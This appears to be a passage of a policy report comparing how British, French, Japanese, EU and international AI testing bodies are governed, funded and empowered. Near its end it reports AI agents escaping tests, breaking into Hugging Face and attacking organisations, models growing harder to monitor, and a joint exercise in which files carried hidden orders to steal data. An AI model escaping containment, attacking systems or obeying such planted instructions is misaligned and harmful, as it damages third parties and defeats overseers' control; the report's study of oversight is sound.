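Critics of a security mandate can object to what it leaves out and to the work it might add. An AI system that screens job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people even if it has no hacking ability. If the country's best-equipped testers ignore that kind of harm, the government may learn about it only after people have suffered. The government answers that other programmes deal with bias and that its testers should concentrate on the gravest risks.

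AISI's list of posts gives some evidence of what happened after the renaming. No title between February 2025 and October 2026 mentions bias or discrimination, but no earlier title does either. The institute kept working on other effects on society. It studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, how they persuade people, whether they flatter their users and whether they say they are AI when asked. It also ran a pilot study on how much AI raises productivity at work. In February 2026 it announced grants from a fund that had reached £27 million for 60 projects on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

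So the ministers' claim of continuity holds up fairly well, and the institute did not become solely a cyber and weapons laboratory. New funding, however, is more focused on security. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million and set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

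Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI in defence. She argued that such models can themselves endanger national security, because hackers can exploit their weaknesses and adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed the prospect of the UK institute investigating these risks, but feared that superficial tests would give the models a "clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted evaluators kept apart from partnerships with industry.

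Her worry about industry had some basis. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth and public services. The unit that negotiated it was separate from the institute that tests Anthropic's models, but both were then part of the same ministry. The institute has since published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, which suggests such ties have not silenced it.

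There is less evidence on military use. The institute has not announced in any of its posts that a model is fit for the armed forces, and its cyber tests measure what attackers could do with a model. But any work for the Ministry of Defence might be secret, so we can't rule it out from the public list. If Dstl uses the institute's results when it advises the armed forces on what to buy, a test designed to protect the public could serve as the superficial approval that Khlaaf feared.

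### Testing with other people's permission

In September 2026, UK AISI's voluntary agreements with developers proved fragile. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to a set of US organisations. Reports then emerged that the US had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

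The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Sean Cairncross, who heads the office, had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If both reports are right, the same White House office affected what the American institute could publish and what the British one could test.

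On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said he was confident this would continue, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute's skill and money are of little use without access to the models, and British ministers cannot order an American company to provide it.

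### No power to stop a release

When UK AISI finds that a model is dangerous, the developer decides what to do. Neither the institute nor ministers have published a level of hacking ability that a model may not exceed, so each company sets its own limits and judges whether its models have reached them. In *Path to Astra*, for example, OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that Astra met the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability. UK AISI had tested the model and could publish its findings, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, made the decision and chose the safeguards.

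The institute has moved within government, but its powers have not changed. Andy Burnham abolished the technology department on his first day as prime minister in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced that the institute would move to that department, which supports the prime minister. The institute is now closer to people who could act on its warnings and to people who might not want those warnings made public. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Such departures are a serious risk for the institute because its influence depends on its experts.

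In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026. That month a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced his own bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), he defined superintelligence by its capacity to override human authorities and so damage national security. The bill was due for debate on 13 November, but it had no government backing and little chance of becoming law.

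Narayan's October plans included possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, so that organisations would report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, pointed out that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She added in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

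In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a more thorough reform. It found that the institute still depended on voluntary cooperation, and it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under its plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence. A separate regulator could demand independent checks of developers' claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

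This would keep the institute out of enforcement, so developers would have less reason to see its scientists as enforcers. It would also leave the defence and intelligence bodies as advisers, with no formal role in deciding which models are too dangerous. But the leading developers are American. A British regulator could keep a model out of the British market, but would have much less control over what a company trains in California or whether the US government lets British scientists test the model first.

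## France and Japan: defence and security bodies in the institutes' governance

British defence and intelligence bodies help UK AISI but have no published role in managing it. In France, however, a security secretariat helps lead the national institute, and in Japan, the defence ministry has seats on the two main bodies that guide the institute.

Officials with a seat in an institute's governance can see its plans and argue about them, but they cannot necessarily write its tests or rule on a model. Separate evidence is needed to show that they hold each of those powers.

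### INESIA and the prime minister's security secretariat

Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, inaugurated the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise lead the institute, according to the national measurement and testing laboratory (LNE, 2025).

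The SGDSN comes under the prime minister's office, as InDiplomacy notes, and is not the defence ministry, despite its name. It is the kind of coordinating secretariat described at the start. The organisation chart in its *Rapport d'activité 2024* includes offices for arms exports, non-proliferation and the protection of secrets, a service that watches for foreign interference online, and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.

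Through ANSSI, one of INESIA's four members, the SGDSN contributes specialists to the institute as well as helping to lead it. The other three members are Inria, which does computer science research; PEReN, a centre of expertise on regulating digital services; and LNE, which had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics. None of these three is a security agency, so INESIA has testing experts from outside the security services, though it probably relies most on ANSSI for expertise on cyberattacks.

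INESIA is an arrangement between existing public bodies and has no legal personality of its own, so one of those bodies, or the state, would presumably have to sign any agreement for early access to a model. Judging how far the security bodies shaped a particular result would require knowing which member did the work.

INESIA's published aims are broad. LNE lists three missions for it, including evaluating reliability and performance. The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) presents INESIA, along with education and local discussions about AI, as a way to create public trust in the technology. Neither aim requires limiting what models can do, and there is no sign that the SGDSN sets such a limit or decides which models companies may release.

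ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) lists its five missions: defending critical systems and the victims of major attacks, studying threats, sharing expertise, supporting partners, and regulating cybersecurity. None involves breaking into other countries' systems, so ANSSI has less reason than the NSA to keep a software flaw secret. But its regulatory role could make developers cautious about what they show INESIA.

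#### A risk analysis with the defence ministry

The French defence ministry has worked with all four members of INESIA, though not under the institute's name. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA* (February 2025) analysed the cyber risks that AI systems face. AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, contributed, as did Inria, LNE, PEReN and the data protection authority. ANSSI says 19 international partners signed the document, including the German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies.

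ANSSI later used the analysis to design a crisis exercise (ANSSI, 2025). AI professionals and cybersecurity experts worked through an attack on an AI system and explored how organisations could share information about serious incidents.

This work shows that a document with military contributors can win broad international support. The subject made agreement easier, because every signatory wants to protect its AI systems from attack and none had to reveal how it attacks others' systems. ANSSI led the work, so it is not evidence that the defence ministry has a part in INESIA.

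### Japan's council and committee

Japan set up its institute in February 2024. The secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that the economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026) lists 12 participating ministries and agencies, including the defence ministry, and five public research and technical bodies. The National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, takes part through the Cabinet Secretariat.

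As deputy director Hiramoto (平本, 2024) explained in *AI 規制について*, the institute gives technical support to the parts of government that regulate AI.

An inter-ministry council sits above Japan's AI Safety Institute. Under its charter, the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (2024), members are to consider government policy on AI safety together. Officials from the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat are full members, but the Cabinet Office's science and technology staff run the meetings.

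The institute's director chairs a steering committee that deals with the institute's own work. According to Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱* (2025), the committee meets about once a month, and both security bodies have seats on it. A smaller group meets about once a week. Its members come from the Cabinet Office, the ministries for communications, science and the economy, and the institute's staff. The two security bodies have no seats in this group, although it can invite other officials. The civilian ministries therefore have many more chances to influence daily work.

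#### What the council decides

The council has a major role on paper. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) says that the Cabinet Office and other ministries set the institute's policy direction, and that the institute follows it in its work on tests and standards.

The published minutes record more modest activity. The first liaison meeting of ministries involved with Japan's AI Safety Institute lasted 35 minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024). Sanae Takaichi, then the minister responsible for science policy, asked the ministries for cooperation and staff. In June 2024, the Cabinet Office presented the government's AI strategy, and members discussed a partnership with research bodies. The Cabinet Office recorded that in March 2025 they heard about the institute's past year and its plans.

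The minutes of these three meetings contain no formal decision and attribute no opinion to the defence ministry or the National Security Secretariat. The minutes are brief summaries, and the council also met informally between May and July 2025, so either body could have expressed views that the minutes do not record. But their membership alone does not prove that they influenced the institute's work.

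### Guides for companies, and no security tests

The institute's early output was mostly advice for companies. The institute defines AI safety broadly, including fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. British ministers, by contrast, kept bias out of UK AISI's remit.

Its two main guides cover what to look for when evaluating an AI system and how to red-team one. The institute revised both in March 2025 and added a worked example of red-teaming on a prototype system. In September it released free software and data that turn the guides into tests. About ten companies then joined a group to suggest improvements.

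Because the code and data are public, a foreign official can inspect the method and run the same tests. Sharing them is fairly easy because the tools are meant to help businesses check ordinary products. A question that tests whether a customer service chatbot gives harmful answers is of little use to a hostile state.

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan to strengthen the country's AI safety institute, found that the institute did not test from a national security or cybersecurity standpoint for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to manipulate users' beliefs. It also found that the institute could not properly build evaluation tools or test models by itself. Contractors, including NEC, had developed an automated testing tool that the institute published under its own name.

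The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of people and money. The institute had 31 staff, some of whom also worked elsewhere, while UK AISI had about 200.

This finding is better evidence about influence than the membership lists are. The defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat had held seats for two years, yet the institute was doing none of the security testing they might be expected to want. They may not have asked for it, or the institute may have been unable to provide it.

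### What the 2026 plan would change

In December 2025 Takaichi, by then prime minister, called for an institute of about 200 people, similar to Britain's. The government provided ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget. Under the draft plan of April 2026, the institute would grow to 60 staff and then 100, with new equipment for testing advanced models.

Officials wanted the institute to find out whether misuse of new models could cause serious harm. The proposed subjects included chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. The first models would come from companies that had signed cooperation agreements, as Anthropic had in October 2025.

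The plan would also bring the security bodies closer to the work in several ways:

- The institute would collect and assess information about AI incidents and share it with the defence ministry, the National Security Secretariat, the national cybersecurity office and others.
- It would consult the defence ministry, the police and the cybersecurity office on work related to national security.
- Of 13 officials whom ministries were to lend to the institute, three would handle AI security and national security.
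- The institute would use Japan's security clearance system to protect sensitive information.

Under these proposals, the defence ministry would receive information that might not be made public and would have a say in how the institute develops its security work. It would not run the tests or have a veto over them. The Cabinet Office and the economy ministry would remain the institute's main funders. Officials were also considering making the Cabinet Office a joint supervisor of the institute, which would require a change in the law.

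The plan was still a draft when officials discussed it on 7 April. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *第３回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026) lists attendees from the National Security Secretariat and the defence ministry, but does not record who asked which questions.

If the institute starts testing whether models can help make weapons, it will have to withhold some of the test questions and answers, so other countries will not be able to check these tests as easily as they can check its guides.

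### The defence ministry's own rules

Japan's Ministry of Defense writes separate rules for the AI it uses. Its *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024) sets out seven priority areas: finding and identifying targets, intelligence, command and control, logistics, uncrewed systems, cybersecurity and office work. Under this policy, AI is to support human judgment, and people must stay involved.

To reduce the risks, the defence ministry drew on the government's civilian guidelines for AI businesses, including their principles on safety and fairness. The civilian institute now helps the economy ministry update those guidelines. In this case, the documented influence runs from the civilian side to the military.

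A second document, the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025), covers weapons and other equipment. Defence Minister Nakatani announced it on 6 June 2025. It requires the ministry to classify AI equipment and provides for a legal and policy review and a technical review. The ministry says projects must comply with international and domestic law and fit international discussions on autonomous weapons. Because the rules are published, companies also know what to expect before they join a project.

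If a company developed a navigation model for both delivery drones and an uncrewed naval vessel, it could use the institute's guides to check the delivery version, but the defence ministry's guideline would apply to research on the vessel. The ministry therefore controls the standard for its own equipment but not the one for commercial products.

### Seats, testing and control

The table compares what is publicly established about each body's role, with the NSA included because its powers go furthest.

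| Body | Seat in governance | Role in testing | Control of a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGDSN (France) | Leads INESIA jointly with the enterprise directorate | Its agency ANSSI is one of INESIA's four members | No sign of any |
| French defence ministry | Not among INESIA's leaders or members | No sign of any in INESIA. Its AI agency helped with ANSSI's risk analysis | No sign of any |
| National Security Secretariat (Japan) | Council and steering committee | No sign of any. It would receive incident information under the 2026 draft | No sign of any |
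| Japanese defence ministry | Council and steering committee | No sign of any. The institute would consult it on security work under the 2026 draft | Rules for its own equipment only |
| NSA (United States) | Member of the TRAINS Taskforce | A central part in classified cyber tests | Final say on the cyber threshold or its application |

The SGDSN has the strongest position among the French and Japanese bodies because it jointly leads its institute and can help choose the institute's priorities, while a council member may only be able to comment on them. This role gives the SGDSN an opportunity to shape the tests, but does not prove that it has done so.

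These roles would have different effects on a test of hacking ability. An official with a seat could ask the institute to cover attacks on power stations in the test. A tester could write those tasks, or leave out a method that their own government uses against other countries. Whoever controls the threshold could decide that a model that succeeds in three of ten attempts needs no extra precautions.

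A foreign government deciding how far to trust Japan's results should therefore pay more attention to who writes the new tests and who receives the incident reports than to who sits on the council, because those roles could change hands while the council's membership stayed the same.

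## European law: civilian rules that exclude defence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts into binding law a division between military and commercial AI much like Japan's. It covers AI products sold or used in the 27 member states, except those that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. But it gives a civilian regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, authority over commercial models that could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid.

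### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Under Article 2(3), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems that anyone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies regardless of the type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself.

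Under Recital 24 in the text published by the Council of the EU, when a system changes hands, the purpose of each use decides whether the Act applies. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.

If a company builds a system that finds tanks in drone footage and sells it only to an army, the Act applies to neither the company nor the army.

If a company sells a translation system to businesses and an army later uses it to read intercepted messages, the army's use is outside the Act, whether or not the army modifies the system. The company must still comply with the Act for the system it sells to businesses. The same is true if the company marketed the system for both business and military use from the start.

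Finally, suppose the army lends its drone system to a rescue service that is searching for flood victims. The Act then applies, even if the loan is temporary, and the rescue service must make sure the system complies. The Act would also apply if the police borrowed the system, because law enforcement and public security are not excluded purposes. What the Act requires depends on the product, and the rules for most high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

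The exclusion refers to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from general-purpose models. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can do many kinds of task, while a system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot. A developer that trained a general-purpose model for a single army could still argue that the general limit on national security protected it, but the argument would be much harder to make if the developer also sold the model to the public.

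### Why commercial models still carry duties

The leading developers sell the same models to students, banks and ministries, so a defence contract does not exempt them from the Act. The EU regulates these models as products that could harm the public, even when intelligence agencies also watch for the same harm.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This threshold measures the size of the training run rather than the model's ability to hack, but it is public, while the NSA's threshold is classified.

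According to Help Net Security, the Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. It also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, neither of which Lutnick named in his instructions to the US centre.

Article 55 gives developers of these models four main duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a signatory can use it to show that it complies with the Act. For a laboratory with a strong hacking model, the Code's safety and security chapter works roughly as follows:

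1. The laboratory writes a framework that explains how it identifies and measures risks, and at what level it would consider a risk unacceptable.
2. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
3. It brings in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the laboratory cannot find qualified evaluators.
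4. It protects the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy, against outsiders and its own staff.
5. It gives the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases.
6. After release, it watches for problems and reports serious incidents. It has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

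The Code also requires a company to assign four internal responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes as overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the same manager had to launch the hacking model and confirm that it was safe, nobody would be well placed to object to the launch.

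Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, describes outside testing as a duty under the Act. A developer that has not signed the Code might dispute her reading, because Article 55 itself requires evaluation, while the Code sets out the role of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent these evaluators need to be.

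### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrective steps. It can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

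Unlike UK AISI, the AI Office can, at least on paper, insist on access to a model and then keep it off the market.

The AI Office began by sending two sets of formal requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August and is probably the better source, because his firm represents developers before the Office.

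The next requests concerned AI agents that had escaped from tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission wrote to both companies in October. On 6 November it sent more questions, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, which affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

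Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission has also admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A legal duty to report therefore gives the regulator more information than a voluntary promise would, but it does not guarantee that the information is complete.

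Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although some news outlets called the October letters an investigation. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings before the end of the year or in January.

In November several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to back the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office already had the legal powers but needed political backing, money and technical expertise.

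### Can the Office reach a model before its release?

All these incidents happened during tests, and some of the models were not on the market. The Act mostly regulates products that someone sells or puts into service. Recital 25 excludes research, testing and development before release, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says the same about research and prototyping.

But the Commission also told Soares that the systemic-risk duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told her that experts had not agreed on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same question in October, when *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported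 that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offered a compromise. The Commission would not apply the rules during a test, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested another option, treating an escape as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

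The official's reading fits the recital more easily, but it lets the regulator act only after an escape. It also leaves the AI Office weakest in the weeks before release, when a developer may already have given the model to US government testers. A model offered only to American organisations might never come under the Office's authority. Stan's report says the Commission can evaluate models before release, but until a court rules, a developer has reasonable grounds to contest such a demand.

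### Who holds the European standard

EU legislators set the duties, and independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and governments. Neither the law nor the Code sets a maximum level of hacking ability for models. Developers choose their own limits, as they do in Britain, but they must explain them to a regulator that can reject the explanation.

Developers and their outside evaluators do most of the testing. The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts assists it. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the lead scientific adviser. The November letter warned that the most demanding duties still relied on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. Without that capacity,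 the Office would have to rely on developers' claims, as NIST relied on the NSA's for Dual EC.

The Commission decides whether a developer has complied, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Act gives no defence ministry or intelligence agency a vote on that decision. A security agency could still advise its own government's representatives in Brussels.

The results go first to the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Code asks developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders will therefore often see only part of the evidence, although they can read the rules.

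### When another government has classified the evidence

Suppose an American laboratory submits its hacking model to the NSA under Executive Order 14409. The agency tells the laboratory's cleared staff that the model crosses the classified threshold because it can break into a type of industrial controller that the laboratory never tested it against. The laboratory then wants to sell the model in Europe, where it must assess the risk of cyberattack and report on it to the AI Office.

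The developer can give the AI Office its own test results but not the NSA's finding, so its report would omit a danger the developer knows about. If it adds safeguards for industrial controllers, it may be unable to explain why. The AI Office can promise to keep the information confidential, but that does not entitle its staff to read classified American information.

The Code addresses part of this problem. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted model reports unless national security laws that bind them require redactions, so the laboratory could black out the finding without breaking the Code. But the Code is voluntary and cannot limit the Commission's power under Article 91 of the Act to ask for more. Mondaq notes that such a request must warn of possible fines for incomplete information.

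Once the laboratory knows where to look, it can often get around this by running its own unclassified test on industrial controllers and reporting the result, provided that US officials do not treat the choice of test as secret too. US officials could also share the finding with cleared officials in a European government, but those officials might not be able to pass it to the AI Office.

Access to the model could cause a second conflict. When the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold models from UK AISI, the developers could comply without breaking British law. If US officials made the same request about the AI Office, and the Commission had ordered access, a developer would have to defy one of them or keep the model out of Europe.

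Both conflicts are hypothetical. They follow from the two sets of rules, and the reported American request concerned Britain, not the EU.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. It opened the treaty for signature that September, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It contains no capability tests and creates no office that can inspect a model.

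Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention entirely, which follows from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it must still act consistently with international law, including its human rights obligations, and respect its democratic institutions.

An intelligence agency that used AI to search citizens' messages could therefore be exempt from the convention's rules on AI, but it would still be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights if its country is a party to that treaty. The AI Act's exclusion does not override human rights law either, although Article 2(3), unlike the convention, does not state this.

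The convention is also clearer about testing. It excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A similar sentence in the AI Act might have settled much of the argument about escaped agents.

### Arguments over the exclusion

EU legislators defended the exclusion in recital 24. They argued that the EU could not take charge of national security through a law on products, because the Treaty on European Union makes it the sole responsibility of each member state. They also held that public international law is a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The laws of war require an army to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and rules written for recruitment software would not help it do that. For intelligence work, they cited its operational needs and the national rules that already govern it.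 According to ECNL (2022), a European civil society organisation, Slovenia had earlier offered a justification for excluding military purposes, when it chaired the Council of the EU and drafted a compromise text.

Critics reply that the exclusion reaches further than the treaty requires. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied when a state made telecoms companies hand data to its intelligence agencies, and that a national security aim did not by itself exempt the companies' work. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts private firms along with the agencies they serve. The article suggests that a future ruling could bring the Act into line with the case law.

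It also warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart. The Act heavily restricts police who scan faces at a demonstration to look for violent offenders, but if an intelligence service scans the same crowd for extremists, the government can claim the exclusion. That would give the government a reason to assign the work to the intelligence service. ECNL found a related problem in the treaties, which sometimes refer to "military" or "defence" matters as if the two were different.

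The word "exclusively" limits this abuse, because a system that the police share with the intelligence service comes under the Act. But a regulator would need evidence of who uses the system, and the government could classify that evidence. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may still apply.

The legislators' case for the exclusion is strongest for weapons, which already have their own body of law and which the EU has little power to regulate. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, where private suppliers and police forces do similar work under different labels. For cyberattack and biological weapons, the exclusion matters less than its wording suggests, because the most capable models are mainly commercial products. A developer cannot avoid the systemic-risk duties by also selling its model to an army, though it may be able to avoid them by never selling the model in Europe.

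## The International Network: cooperation between institutes with different mandates

The international network includes the EU's AI Office, which can fine developers; UK AISI, which can only ask them for access; and the US centre, which has instructions to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The French and Japanese institutes and five others also belong. The members have agreed fairly easily on how to run tests, but have found it much harder to agree on what to tell one another about the results.

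### From Bletchley to San Francisco

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but not on a common way of testing for it.

In Seoul the following May, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI, which made safety one of three aims. Fort notes that they also promised to promote the development and adoption of international standards. China attended the summit but did not sign the declaration.

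The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, planned in Seoul, held its first meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to "minimize harm". The members chose four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

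All four commitments included the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could withhold any result without breaking them. The members did not say who would judge what was appropriate.

### How "safety" left the name

At the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, dozens of countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

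The Network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) that December, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In 2024 the members had wanted a new phase of cooperation "on AI safety", but they now wanted internationally recognised ways of "measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI".

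Measurement is easier to agree on because people with different aims can use the same result. A regulator can use a hacking score to demand safeguards, and an army can use it to choose a product. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre, then called CAISI, said it took part to support technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for US interests. Those aims would have been awkward to pursue in a body whose stated purpose was to minimise harm for everyone.

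The new name changed the members' stated purpose more than their daily work. They had never set limits on what a model may do, and their joint tests had focused on methods from early on. But the old mission gave members stronger grounds than the new one does to ask what the others would do about a dangerous result.

The members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they aimed to compare lessons, try their approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities there. By then the summits' titles had changed from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact".

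### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint testing exercises. The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise in February 2025. Its purpose was to find out whether results change with the language of the test, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the tests in ten languages, and other institutes checked the answers in languages their staff spoke. The Kenyan team found that models answering in Kiswahili sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

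The third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first part, in which the institutes gave two models tasks in nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the model passed only if it refused. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the model had to read contained a hidden order to steal data or money. To pass, the model had to ignore the order and still do the harmless task. A third group of tasks tested whether models handled sensitive information carefully when the instructions were vague.

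Both models did badly. In its best language, the stronger model passed about 57 per cent of the tasks and the weaker one about 35 per cent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best pass rates were around 99 per cent in the earlier exercise, which used conversations instead of agents. The comparison is rough because the models and topics differed.

#### Would another country get the same result?

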